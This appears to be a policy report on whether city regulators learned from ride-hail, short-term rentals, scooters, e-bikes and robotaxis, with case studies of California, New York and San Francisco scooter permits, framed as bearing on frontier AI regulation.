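# Do regulators learn from one disruptive technology to the next? Evidence from cities and its bearing on frontier AI

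## The five technologies and what would count as learning

Since about 2010, city governments have had to deal with a succession of new transport and lodging services: ride-hail, short-term rentals, shared scooters, e-bikes and robotaxis. Most reached the public through a smartphone app, and all came under rules that legislators had written for something older, such as taxis, hotels, bicycles or cars with human drivers. Each time, councils and transport departments had to choose, often quickly and with little information, whether to ban the service, license it or leave it alone.

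The same institutions, and sometimes the same officials, dealt with several disruptive technologies in a row, which gives a rare chance to see whether regulators improve with practice. The answer matters beyond transport and housing because governments are now deciding how to handle the release of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) with only a few years of experience.

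Here, a wave is the arrival of one new technology or business model in many cities within a few years. The table lists the five waves, and its last column shows how powers are divided in the United States.

| Wave | What it was | When it reached cities | Whose space or market it used | Who held power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail | App-based car services with private drivers, such as Uber and Lyft | San Francisco from 2010; most large US cities by 2015 | City streets; the taxi market | Cities or state utility regulators at first, later mostly states |
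| Short-term rentals | Homes or rooms let for days or weeks, usually through a platform such as Airbnb | From 2008; large numbers by the early 2010s | Residential buildings; the hotel market and the stock of long-term housing | Cities, through zoning, housing and tax rules, unless the state steps in |
| Shared scooters | Rental electric scooters that companies leave on the street and riders unlock by phone | Santa Monica, California, from 2017; dozens of cities in 2018 | Sidewalks and bike lanes | Cities, as managers of the street, within state vehicle law |
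| E-bikes | Bicycles with electric motors, some in rental fleets and many in private hands | Late 2010s, with fast growth from 2020 | Streets, bike lanes and the apartments where owners charge batteries | Federal product rules, state vehicle classes, city rules on street use |
| Robotaxis | Cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver | Phoenix suburbs from 2020; San Francisco from 2022 | City streets; the taxi and ride-hail market | States for permission to operate, the federal government for vehicle safety; cities very little |

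The dates are rough, and the waves overlapped. New York City froze the number of ride-hail licences in 2018 (Deighton-Smith 2021, *Regulating app-based mobility services*, a guidance paper for the OECD). Scooters appeared in dozens of other American cities that same year. A regulator could easily be correcting its rules for one technology before it had drafted any for the next.

### Where a city's powers come from

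An American city can regulate only what its state allows. The US Constitution does not mention cities, and in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court treated them as subdivisions that a state may merge, shrink or abolish as it sees fit. In some states the courts apply Dillon's Rule, named after a nineteenth-century Iowa judge, under which a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those the grant necessarily implies, and those the city cannot function without. Other states give their cities home rule, a general power over local affairs, and many mix the two, with home rule only for larger cities. Even under home rule, a state law usually overrides a conflicting local one in most states. State preemption, in which a state law removes or limits a city's power to regulate something, became a common response to local ride-hail rules.

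The same city can therefore have strong power over one technology and almost none over another. Cities usually manage their own sidewalks, so a scooter company needs the city's consent. But states handle driver licensing and vehicle registration, and the federal government regulates the safety design of cars, so city officials may have firm opinions about robotaxis and no power to act on them. Any judgement about learning has to allow for this, because a city that did nothing about robotaxis may have learned a great deal from ride-hail but had no way to use it.

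European cities also get their powers from national or regional law, but those powers are more secure. Many national constitutions protect local self-government, and every member of the Council of Europe has ratified a charter that commits it to the principle. National law can still determine what a city may allow. When Deighton-Smith wrote, old vehicle laws kept e-scooters illegal in most of the United Kingdom, including London, while Paris was choosing three companies to run them. European Union law also affects what governments can regulate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, which left governments free to license it, and in 2019 that Airbnb provides an online intermediary service, which EU law shields from many national restrictions.

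### What learning means

May (1999), in *Fostering Policy Learning*, called policy learning "an elusive concept", and its meaning in official usage is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) is a guide to regulatory sandboxes, testbeds and living labs, which are settings for trying out new products before or alongside ordinary regulation. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, use "regulatory learning" for one of three goals a government may have when it reviews old rules. The other two are checking whether a rule is still relevant and improving that particular rule.

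To compare cities, this report defines regulatory learning more strictly, as a change in how a regulator acts that is caused by evidence from experience and brings results closer to the regulator's stated goals. Learning within a wave means improving the rules for a technology already present, while learning across waves means handling a new technology better because of experience with an earlier one. A city could learn very well within waves without ever learning across them.

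This definition excludes lessons that don't change how a regulator acts. The Bennett School (2019), a public policy institute at Cambridge, points to public inquiries as a place where people draw lessons that nobody then applies. The definition also excludes new rules that result entirely from an election or a lawsuit, because evidence has to cause the change.

The requirement that learning produce better results is more debatable. *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state* (Hall, 1990) defines policy learning as deliberately adjusting the aims or methods of policy in response to experience and new information, whether or not the adjustment succeeds. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) also defines learning as a process, with good reason, since if learning simply meant improvement, it would be true by definition that learning helps organisations. A regulator can also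 read the evidence correctly, change its rules sensibly and still see results get worse because rents rose or a pandemic emptied the streets. Requiring better results is workable only if they are checked separately from whether rules follow evidence, so that a city can pass one check and fail the other.

Several older theories help to identify what kind of change has taken place. The best known comes from the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, whose *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation notices an error and changes its methods but keeps its values. In double-loop learning, it changes its values too. They illustrate this with the cybernetician Ross Ashby's example of a thermostat, which opens and closes a valve to hold a room at the set temperature. The second loop is whatever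 leads someone to change the setting. A city that moves its scooter parking bays after complaints about blocked sidewalks is engaged in single-loop learning. Double-loop learning starts if the city begins to ask whether clutter should be its main worry, given that scooters might replace some car trips.

Hall, a political scientist who studied British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, draws finer distinctions. A policy has goals, instruments that serve the goals, and settings for the instruments. If the goal is to ease elderly people's financial problems, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its amount. First-order learning changes settings, second-order learning changes instruments, and third-order learning changes the goals along with the instruments and settings. For a city, raising a fleet cap (a limit on how many vehicles a company may deploy) is first-order. Replacing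 the cap with a fee per vehicle is second-order, and deciding that ride-hail policy should aim for fewer car trips instead of a stable taxi trade is third-order.

Hall modelled the third kind of learning on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a framework gives way after it has collected too many anomalies. Ride-hail produced a clear anomaly for taxi regulation. Much of that regulation assumed two strangers in a car with some cash, so it required displayed driver identification, background checks and cameras. An app identifies both people, records the route and removes the cash, so Deighton-Smith could argue that it met some of the old safety aims by other means. But Hall also warned that rival frameworks seldom share data that could be used to judge between them, so the outcome depends partly on who has authority and allies. This makes the largest kind of learning the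 hardest to distinguish from a shift in power.

A further distinction, between learning about policy and learning about politics, addresses that problem. The political scientist Peter May drew it in *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992). Policy learning covers which tools work and what the problem is, while political learning covers tactics for getting a measure through. A council learns about policy when it finds out that marked parking bays keep sidewalks clear, and about politics when it finds out how to pass a fleet cap despite a company's advertising campaign against it. The two kinds of learning don't always compete. Biegelbauer (2016), in *How different forms of policy learning influence each other*, drew on 48 expert interviews about Austrian innovation policy and found that officials sometimes needed political learning before a radical new policy could make progress. Companies learn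 about politics too, and have most obviously used what they learned in state legislatures.

Levitt and March describe the two learning errors that matter most for cities. One is superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misread which action led to which outcome. For example, company data cited by Deighton-Smith show that reported scooter accident rates fell between late 2018 and late 2019, possibly because riders were getting used to the machines. A city that introduced a speed limit during those months could easily credit the limit for the drop.

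A competency trap is subtler. An organisation does tolerably well with an inferior procedure, uses it more, gets better at it, and so never gains enough practice with the superior one to see its advantage. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example. The city version is a transport department that has become good at scooter permits and reaches for a permit again when the trouble comes from privately owned e-bikes, which have no operator to sign one. (A permit is official permission to operate that carries conditions and that the city can withdraw.)

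It also matters who does the learning. In *The lessons of learning*, Bennett and Howlett (1992) compared five theories and concluded that they covered three different processes. Officials learn about procedures and change their organisation, networks of specialists learn about instruments and change programmes, and broad policy communities learn new ideas and change the whole approach. "The city learned" may mean any of these, or only that one capable manager learned and then took another job.

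### The five tests

A reader can check all this against a city's record by asking the same five questions about every wave.

1. Timing: did binding rules come before large-scale launch, and if not, how many months after?
2. Data: does the regulator see what the company does?
3. Enforcement: can the regulator fine a company, suspend it or remove it?
4. Revision: do the rules change on evidence?
5. Results: did outcomes move toward the stated goals?

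An old ban that happens to cover a new technology should not count as an early rule. Vehicle laws in many places made e-scooters illegal on roads and sidewalks before anyone had thought of renting them out, so those laws reflect no judgement about scooters. A late rule is not always a mistake, either. Paris did not regulate shared scooters for well over a year after they appeared in mid-2018. Deighton-Smith presents this as a deliberate choice, because the likely benefits seemed larger than some short-term nuisance and a delay lets a government see which problems need rules and which the companies can fix themselves. The timing test therefore measures only the gap between a technology's arrival and its regulation, and the results cover whether that gap did harm.

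Data comes next because much else depends on it. When shared scooters first appeared, there were no safety statistics on which to base the first rules. Ride-hail was about a decade old when Deighton-Smith found little information on whether its cars were safer than taxis. Without such data, regulators can still act decisively, but they cannot know whether their decisions are right.

Enforcement covers both legal powers and the means to use them. Some cities impound badly parked scooters and charge the company to get them back. Withdrawing the company's permit is a stronger penalty. A city that has the legal power to fine companies but no inspectors to find violations meets this test only formally.

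There is good evidence that governments are generally bad at revising their rules. Bennear and Wiener observe that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, and that progress has been slow. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for federal programmes that both committed in advance to re-examining a rule and gathered new evidence for the review. Of the 32 reported initiatives they collected, mostly in health, safety and the environment, five qualified. More than half were excluded because the researchers could not confirm that anything had happened or because the changes were minor. Some of the rest changed rules without seeking new evidence. Others gathered evidence without changing rules. For example, a highway safety programme published studies of past rules, but its own staff knew of no case in which a study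 had led to a change.

US air quality regulation is the strongest of the five cases and passes the test. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often run late, and has sometimes begun a review only after a court order. Still, it moved its standard for airborne particles from all suspended dust to particles under 10 micrometres, and then to those under 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more of the damage.

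More revision is not always better. *Regulatory Trial and Error* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) points out that companies need some stability to plan. According to Levitt and March, a regulator that keeps changing a rule before it can see the effect of the last change is also likely to drift at random. A rule with a scheduled review after a reasonable interval does better on this test than one that a council amends every few months.

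Results are the hardest to establish. The obvious method is to compare outcomes before and after a rule, or between places with and without it. ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a recommendation from the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats such variation as the key to learning. But it warns that if accidents fall after a safety rule, the cause may be the rule or equipment changes the industry made at the same time for its own reasons. Basic facts can also be in dispute. Different researchers have found that ride-hail increases congestion, reduces it, or has no effect on it.

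### Changes that look like learning

If a city took three years to regulate ride-hail and three months to regulate scooters, it may have learned from regulating ride-hail, but at least four other things could explain the faster response.

Scooters may have been easier to regulate than ride-hailing. A ride-hail car looks like any other car, whereas a scooter left on the sidewalk is easy to notice and can trip people. Scooter companies also needed the city's own property to do business, which gave officials leverage they never had over Uber.

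Organisations judge success against targets, and Levitt and March note that both the indicator and the target level tend to change over time. A city that set out to protect taxi drivers and later announces that its aim was shorter waiting times can report success without having changed anything. The results test therefore has to use the goals the city stated when it made the rule. If the city changed its goals openly, after debating the evidence, that may be double-loop learning and deserves credit as such.

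Companies change their own conduct. Early dockless bike-share firms took cash deposits, which raised consumer protection questions. The industry soon dropped the practice and the issue faded, so a city would have looked effective whether or not it had a rule against deposits. Companies were also learning from earlier fights with city halls, so a smoother launch may have had little to do with the regulator.

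Stricter rules are not necessarily better, so measuring learning by how strict a city became can mislead. Deighton-Smith argues for restraint, saying that ride-hail delivered large gains partly by ending artificial shortages created by taxi regulation, and that caps on scooter numbers may weaken competition without solving much. When Mexico City auctioned scooter quotas in 2019, the winning bids were between 379 and 736 dollars a year per vehicle, while a scooter cost roughly 300 to 500 dollars. Safety fears also went beyond the evidence. Later figures showed about the same risk of death per trip for shared scooters as for bicycles, though limited evidence on hospital admissions looks worse for scooters.

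Loosening a rule can count as learning, just as tightening one can, but the argument for lighter rules has to pass the same tests. That argument appears in guidance that starts from a preference for permissive regulation, and Deighton-Smith concedes that nobody yet had data on whether scooter rules reduced deaths or injuries. On that evidence, neither a city nor its critics could know whether its cap was useful.

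Politics can also change rules without any learning. Many governments first tried to keep ride-hail out, then gave way to consumer demand and adopted light rules, then faced calls for heavier ones. Political pressure alone would explain three policies in a few years, though the sequence may look like a regulator learning by trial and error. Argyris and Schön argue that when one faction simply defeats another, or the two fight to a draw, the dispute ends for now but neither side understands it any better.

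Bennett and Howlett doubted that anyone could fully solve the problem. To prove learning, a researcher would have to show that the change would not have happened without it, and often the change itself is the only evidence of learning. They advised studying a few comparable cases closely, through archives and interviews. For cities, that means looking for evidence such as a staff report that cites experience with ride-hailing as the reason for a scooter permit, or a data clause that reappears from one set of rules to the next. It also means comparing cities that went through an earlier wave of technology with cities that missed it. Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another, complicates that comparison because a city that never had the trouble can copy the rules of one that did.

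## Ride-hail and the cost of regulating after launch

Ride-hail is the baseline for judging later technologies, because few city officials had dealt with a company that launched first and argued about the law afterwards. This section uses California to show how such a company became legal and New York to show what a city could still do years later.

### How an unlicensed service became legal

Uber opened in San Francisco in June 2010 as a way to summon limousines by phone. The cars and drivers already had licences from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that regulates limousines, while cities regulate taxis. Limousines, unlike taxis, have to be booked beforehand and can't be hailed in the street. Taxi drivers complained that a car arriving minutes after a tap on a screen was effectively a taxi. In October 2010 both the CPUC and the city's transport agency, the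 SFMTA, ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017), which drew on 27 interviews with regulators, politicians, company leaders and taxi representatives, found no evidence that the CPUC tried to enforce its order.

Two rivals, Sidecar and Lyft, went further in 2012 by signing up private drivers with no commercial licence. Their executives had read the rules, consulted both regulators and concluded that compliance would kill the business. So they launched without permits, in June and August, and relied on a California exemption for carpools, which needed no permit if the ride was work-related, incidental to the driver's own trip and not mainly for profit. Sidecar made riders enter a destination so it could say its drivers were already going that way, and both companies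 asked for "suggested donations" instead of fares. Christiane Hayashi, who ran taxi regulation at the SFMTA, called the carpool label "the biggest lie in the world".

Uber first responded to the newcomers by asking the CPUC to shut them down. When that didn't happen quickly, it added UberX, its own cheaper service, in July 2012. Weak enforcement had rewarded the companies that broke the rules and given a competitor good reason to do the same.

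The CPUC fined each of the three companies $20,000. In December 2012 it began writing new rules, and in 2013 it settled with all three so that they could keep operating in the meantime. By 2014 a quarter of San Francisco residents used ride-hail at least once a month.

CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) came out that September, fifteen months after Sidecar's public launch. The companies lost almost every legal argument. Uber had argued that it was only a software firm, and that offering an app did not make it a transport company, just as showing people their electricity use did not make Google a power company. The commissioners replied that Google took no money from those customers, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share. They also rejected the argument that payments were "donations", citing a 1965 precedent about a skating rink that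 wanted to offer its customers transport. Under that precedent, even a free ride counts as paid transport if it brings the operator business.

Although the companies fell under its limousine powers, the CPUC chose not to apply the ordinary limousine rules to them. It created a new category, the transportation network company, for firms that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Each firm needed a state permit and insurance of at least a million dollars per incident. Firms also had to check drivers' criminal and driving records, train drivers and put their cars through a 19-point inspection. The CPUC set no limit on the number of cars.

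The companies were to carry out most of these checks themselves, which the SFMTA had objected to in its August 2013 comments on the draft. Uber had welcomed the draft in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), saying that UberX already had the safeguards it would require.

Lobbying explains only part of this outcome. Flores and Rayle mainly credit two officials. Mayor Ed Lee's office protected the companies from the SFMTA and steered the issue to the state, and Michael Peevey, the CPUC's president, led his agency to legalise them. Both were responding to years of failing taxi service and to city hall's desire to keep technology companies in the city.

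### Riders as a lobby

San Francisco's experience became typical of US cities. In *Uber Über Regulation?*, Tzur (2019) examined the 40 largest and found that regulators approved ride-hail in 31 of them (77.5 percent). They rarely took harsh action even while the services were illegal. This is surprising under the standard theory of regulation, in which a small, organised industry beats a large, scattered public. Taxi interests were organised and did slow approval somewhat. But Uber organised the riders, who each had too little at stake to do it themselves. It paid for the campaign, told riders what was happening, gave them an easy way to complain, and then took much of the benefit.

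*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) follows the fight over ride-hail through city councils, state legislatures and courts. It describes "challenger capture", in which a newcomer sways the regulator to its own advantage, whereas in ordinary regulatory capture established firms do so to keep rivals out. The newcomer first gets away with ignoring the existing rules, which stay on the books. It then largely gets the separate set of rules it wants, while taxis remain under the old ones. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), an earlier paper by the same scholars, reports that 34 states had passed ride-hail laws by August 2016, some of which overrode stricter city rules.

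Councils and legislatures dealt with safety, insurance and competition, and there Uber could mobilise riders and also drivers, who could sign a petition with a tap in the app. Drivers' pay and employment status went mostly to the courts, where none of the dozens of class actions had reached trial by September 2017. "Capture" describes the handling of pay and employment status better than the handling of safety, insurance and competition. Riders wanted the service, so a council that legalised it was serving many of its voters as well as Uber. Drivers depended on unions, on lawyers who often did best by settling, or on Uber itself to speak for them.

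Germany's experience with Uber suggests that a government can do better by enforcing its rules at once. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares the United States with Germany and Sweden, using interviews, official documents and 631 newspaper articles about Uber. German taxi companies were as well organised as American ones, but they had national associations that went straight to court. Uber launched its service with unlicensed drivers in Berlin in April 2014, and by March 2015 a Frankfurt court had confirmed a nationwide ban. The company never recruited enough drivers to make waits short, so it had few satisfied riders to mobilise.

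Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so Uber could enter as another taxi operator without a fight over medallions. The dispute was about tax. Fares went through Uber's Dutch office, and the tax agency could not see what drivers earned. After undercover operations exposed tax evasion, the government passed a stopgap law and then appointed a commission, which proposed replacing the taximeter with equipment that could report app fares to the authorities. Uber closed its unlicensed service in Sweden in 2016 and kept the licensed one.

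Thelen argues that each country's institutions turned the same company into a different problem, which mobilised different people. Comparing three countries cannot settle how much speed mattered. But Germany's quick action undermines the idea that regulators could do nothing against an app, though it mainly defended an old rule. The German parliament did not reform the law to make room for app-based services until 2021. Sweden comes closest of the three to regulatory learning as this report defines it, because officials found a specific harm, investigated it and designed a rule for it.

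### New York's two attempts at a cap

New York City began with more control than San Francisco. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) licensed every for-hire driver and car, including Uber's, so Uber never had a large fleet of unlicensed private drivers there. But the TLC let any number of drivers who met the licensing requirements work for an app. A yellow taxi needed a medallion, and the city had issued about 13,600 of these transferable permits.

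In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to restrict the growth of large fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "De Blasio" feature to its app, which displayed 25-minute waits and let riders send a protest to the city government. Governor Andrew Cuomo also opposed the cap. The mayor withdrew it in July, after Uber agreed to supply data for the study. The city published the study in January 2016, attributing slower traffic mainly to deliveries, construction and population growth, and dropped the cap.

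In August 2018 the council passed a stronger version. It stopped the TLC from issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and required a minimum rate of pay for drivers. Several things had changed in three years. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Medallion prices had fallen from roughly $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 in 2016, by Thelen's figures, and many owner-drivers could not repay their loans. Several drivers had killed themselves in the months before the vote. The city also now had the companies' trip records, which the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used in a 2018 study for the TLC to estimate that the proposed pay floor would raise the earnings of 85 percent of drivers. It was also harder for Uber to oppose the bill on drivers' behalf when it offered them more money.

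The pay floor took effect in February 2019. Its target was $17.22 an hour after expenses, which the TLC treated as equivalent to a $15 minimum wage for an employee. Since drivers earn by the trip, the TLC had to convert that into a price per trip, and it did so with this formula:

minimum pay = (63.1 cents × miles + 28.7 cents × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger in the car. The TLC first set it at 58 percent for the large companies. At that rate, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes would pay at least $23. If drivers spend more time waiting, the rate falls and each trip has to pay more, so a company bears some of the cost of putting too many cars on the road.

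Uber and Lyft adjusted quickly. In April 2019 they stopped accepting most new drivers in the city, and later that year they began to limit when existing drivers could log in. In a 2020 study of the standard's effects, Koustas, Parrott and Reich found that drivers' pay rose. Two of the three had designed the standard, so an independent study would be stronger evidence. Drivers who were shut out of the apps at quiet hours also lost some of the flexibility that had drawn them to the work.

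The effect of the licence pause on traffic is much less certain. New York State began charging $2.75 on ride-hail trips in the busiest part of Manhattan in the same month that the pay floor started, and a year later the pandemic emptied the streets. The city also tried to limit how long cars could drive empty in Manhattan, but a judge struck that rule down in December 2019. The clearest effect of the pause was to bring back a mild form of the scarcity that had made medallions valuable. The TLC kept the pause in place after the first year, and drivers who had no licensed car had to rent one from somebody who did.

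### What happened to traffic

The best-known measurement of ride-hail's effect on traffic comes from San Francisco. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compared the city's roads in 2010, when Uber had barely started, with those in 2016. They had no trip records from the companies, so they used data that Northeastern University researchers had collected over several weeks in late 2016. Those researchers sent the apps the same requests a customer's phone sends and logged where free cars appeared and disappeared.

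The researchers ran a traffic model without ride-hail to estimate how much population growth, job growth and street changes would have slowed traffic anyway. They then tested whether the remaining slowdown was larger on the stretches of road where ride-hail cars drove and stopped most. Weekday delay, the extra hours vehicles spend on the road because of congestion, rose 62 percent between the two years. Without ride-hail it would have risen 22 percent, so ride-hail accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

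That share depends on the model. The county's transportation authority, several of whose staff worked on the study, had used the same data in 2018 and put the share at about half. San Francisco is also dense, with unusually heavy ride-hail use, so the figure may not apply to other cities. Still, an error in the model's overall growth forecast would not by itself explain why traffic slowed most where the ride-hail cars were. Studies disagree about whether ride-hail worsens or eases traffic, and this one has the advantage of measuring the effect street by street.

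The CPUC had expected the question. Its 2013 decision listed congestion among the topics for a workshop a year later, and required each company to report the start and end zip codes, length and price of every trip. But it let the companies file those reports confidentially, so the county's planners had to reconstruct the trips by scraping the apps.

### The case that late rules helped the public

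Opponents of stricter rules argue that the delay in regulating ride-hail benefited passengers. Mercatus Center's *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* argues generally that well-connected firms use regulation to keep competitors out, and the San Francisco taxi trade is a good example. Voters adopted its medallion system in 1978, and by 1996 the system had survived two lawsuits and five ballot initiatives. The wait for a medallion reached 12 to 15 years. A 2001 report found that a passenger who phoned for a cab had only a 40 percent chance of getting one, and a former taxi official recalled studies showing that cabs never went to Bayview, home to the city's largest black population. Reform through the normal process had been possible for decades but had achieved little.

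The benefit to riders was also large. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimates that UberX riders in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco would have been willing to pay $2.9 billion more than they did in 2015, or about $1.60 more for every dollar they spent. The estimate draws on almost 50 million occasions on which someone opened the app. Uber raised prices in steps when cars were scarce, so two riders in nearly identical conditions could see different prices because one fell just above a rounding point and the other just below. Comparing how many booked at each price shows how demand responds to price.

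The method is sound, although the data came from Uber and one of the researchers worked there. A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only riders, leaving out the people stuck in slower traffic and the taxi owners who lost their savings. It also measures the value of having UberX rather than the value of having it before there were rules.

In San Francisco in 2012, enforcing the existing taxi and limousine rules would have closed ride-hail services. This is the best argument for the companies, and Germany shows that closure was a realistic prospect. But New York suggests that cities had other options. Uber had to use licensed drivers and cars there, and by March 2015 it still had more cars in the city than there were yellow taxis. Riders gained mostly because the number of cars could grow. A city could have lifted the limit on the number of cars and required insurance and driver checks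 from the first day.

Delay did the most harm for the least benefit in insurance. The CPUC warned in 2013 that, until its rules took effect, people hurt in an accident might not be covered by anyone's policy. Some old taxi rules also had a purpose. The National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016) traces much of the detail in big-city taxi regulation to documented abuses, so "taxi monopoly" is a fair description of the limits on entry but not of the safety rules.

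Most legislatures then wrote separate rules for ride-hail, so taxis kept their old costs while facing a new competitor. Critics of taxi regulation also disagree with this approach. Mercatus Center's *Ridesharing vs. Taxis* recommends levelling the field by deregulating taxis extensively. Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, thought US regulators had not been especially innovative and wanted common standards for taxis and ride-hail because passengers substitute one for the other.

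### Scoring the wave

| Test | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Poor: rules came 15 months after private drivers appeared | Mixed: licensing applied on arrival, but a limit on numbers took more than seven years |
| Data | Weak: the state received trip reports, and cities could not use them | Good by 2018: the city had trip records it could analyse |
| Enforcement | Weak at first, stronger later | Good on licences and pay, though a court rejected the limit on empty driving |
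| Revision | Mixed: quick on insurance, slow on traffic | Good in 2018, three years after the first attempt |
| Results | Wider service with basic safety rules, and worse congestion | Higher driver pay, and no clear effect on traffic |

California's enforcement improved once the companies had permits to lose. Before 2013, Uber, Lyft and Sidecar had ignored the CPUC's orders to stop operating. In January 2016 the CPUC found Uber's subsidiary Rasier-CA in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision, fined it $7.6 million and ruled that its permit should be suspended if it did not pay.

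California's fastest correction also concerned insurance. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver waiting for a request hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber denied responsibility because he had no passenger, and the new rules were unclear about drivers waiting for requests. Within a year, both the legislature and the CPUC had acted to require cover while a driver waits with the app on. Regulators were much slower to address traffic. Years after the original decision, the CPUC's *Proposed Decision on Phase II Issues* was still discussing environmental and traffic studies, and it left further issues to a third phase.

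California achieved much of what it set out to do in 2013, when its stated aims were public safety and room for new services. Reducing traffic was never a binding goal, so congestion does not count as a failure under the results test, although San Franciscans suffered from it. New York's 2018 law is a better candidate for learning within a wave. The council had records and a pay study that it lacked in 2015, and the pay formula addressed a problem those records revealed. But the council also faced bankrupt taxi owners, grieving families and a less popular Uber, and these might have produced a cap without any new evidence. The pay floor shows the influence of evidence more clearly, because its formula divides by a utilisation rate, which outrage alone would not have produced.

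## Scooter permits, fleet caps and pilot programmes

If regulators learn from one disruptive technology to the next, scooters are the most likely place to see it. When shared scooters reached San Francisco in March 2018, the companies launched without permits and dealt with city hall afterwards, much as Sidecar and Lyft had six years earlier. A former executive of both Uber and Lyft ran one of the scooter companies, Bird, according to Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018). This time the city had its own law in force within three months, and then refused a permit to every company that had launched without one.

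### From launch to law in eleven weeks

San Francisco had some warning from Santa Monica, where a scooter company had launched in defiance of a local ordinance and prosecutors had filed a criminal complaint, with more than six million dollars in fines at stake. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's council, recorded that episode in a 2018 resolution and noted that it had started on a permit law in early March because it expected a launch soon. Before the law passed, LimeBike (now Lime) put out scooters over the St Patrick's Day weekend, and Bird and Spin followed. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor behind the bill, had hoped that "for the first time we would actually get ahead of the curb", according to SFBay's *San Francisco closes in on electric scooter rules*.

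On March 28 the SFMTA told the three companies that a permit was coming and asked for their business plans. The city attorney sent cease-and-desist letters in mid-April, and on April 24 the supervisors passed the law unanimously. Its main provision, as reported in KTVU's *SF Board of Supervisors approves ordinance requiring permits for e-scooters*, made it a violation to leave a shared scooter on a sidewalk or street without an SFMTA permit. The public works department could pick up any scooter that broke the rule. The law took effect on June 4, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018), and the companies removed their fleets.

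| Service in San Francisco | Launch | First binding rules written for it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail with private drivers | June 2012 | September 2013, from the state | 15 months |
| Dockless bikes | 2018 | 2017, from the city | Rules came first |
| Shared scooters | Mid-March 2018 | June 4, 2018, from the city | 11 weeks |

The ride-hail gap would be 39 months if counted from Uber's first cars in 2010, and the city never gained the power to license ride-hail. San Francisco had already introduced permits once before scooters, for dockless bikes. It finalised the permit application in June 2017, and Uber's Jump became the only permit holder the next year, according to the National League of Cities' *In San Francisco, Keeping Micromobility at Bay* (2019).

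The eleven-week figure slightly overstates how quickly the city acted, because the June law only cleared the sidewalks. Licensed scooters did not appear until October 15, seven months after the launch, and nobody could rent a scooter for the last four of those months. The CPUC, by contrast, had let ride-hail companies keep operating while it wrote the rules. San Francisco's approach left riders without scooters for a summer, and it also gave the scooter companies little time to build the kind of rider lobby that Uber had used.

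### How a scooter permit works

Jeffrey Tumlin, then the SFMTA's director, laid out the current procedure in a memorandum to staff, *FY25-FY26 Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* (Tumlin, 2024). Staff first check that an application is complete and that the company meets the minimum qualifications. They then score nine sections from 1 (bare minimum) to 4. An average below 2 in any section disqualifies the applicant.

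In San Francisco's scoring, a company's plan for safe riding and parking counts for 20 percent of the total. Operations and labour count for 15 percent each, while device safety, pricing, scooters adapted for disabled riders, and experience count for 10 percent each. Sustainability and community engagement make up the last 10 percent. A score of 3 in every section gives 75 points, and in 2024 Spin received 77 and Lime 73. Staff also consider each company's five most recent serious penalties in any city, so misconduct elsewhere can lower its score.

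San Francisco's permit sets a fleet cap, which was 2,750 scooters per company in 2024. Companies that comply with the permit's terms can ask for more, within a citywide limit of 10,000. For the first permits, in 2018, each company paid $5,000 to apply, $25,000 a year and $10,000 towards repairs to city property. The city later charged $75 per vehicle, which paid for most of its 1,225-plus new bike racks, according to *Scooters Are Here, But Where Do They Go?* (Brown, 2021), a survey of the rules in 37 US cities.

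Parking rules differ between cities. San Francisco allows parking only on sidewalks at least nine feet wide and requires riders to lock scooters to something, while Los Angeles accepts sidewalks three feet wide. Permits usually include equity conditions. In San Francisco's first round, one company promised to keep a fifth of its fleet in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and the other promised to keep a fifth in the city's southeast. The permit also requires companies to report where their scooters are, so staff can check the cap without counting scooters by hand. Because permits expire after a year or two, the city can rewrite the conditions at each renewal.

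Twelve companies, including Lyft and Uber's Jump, applied for San Francisco scooter permits in June 2018. The SFMTA chose two smaller firms, Skip and Scoot. Engadget's *Bird, Lime, Uber and Lyft strike out on SF scooter permits* (2018) explains why. Skip had operated only in cities that had given it permission, and Scoot had rented out electric mopeds in San Francisco for almost six years. Scoot also proposed a lockbox with a helmet on each scooter, whereas Bird offered a free helmet on request.

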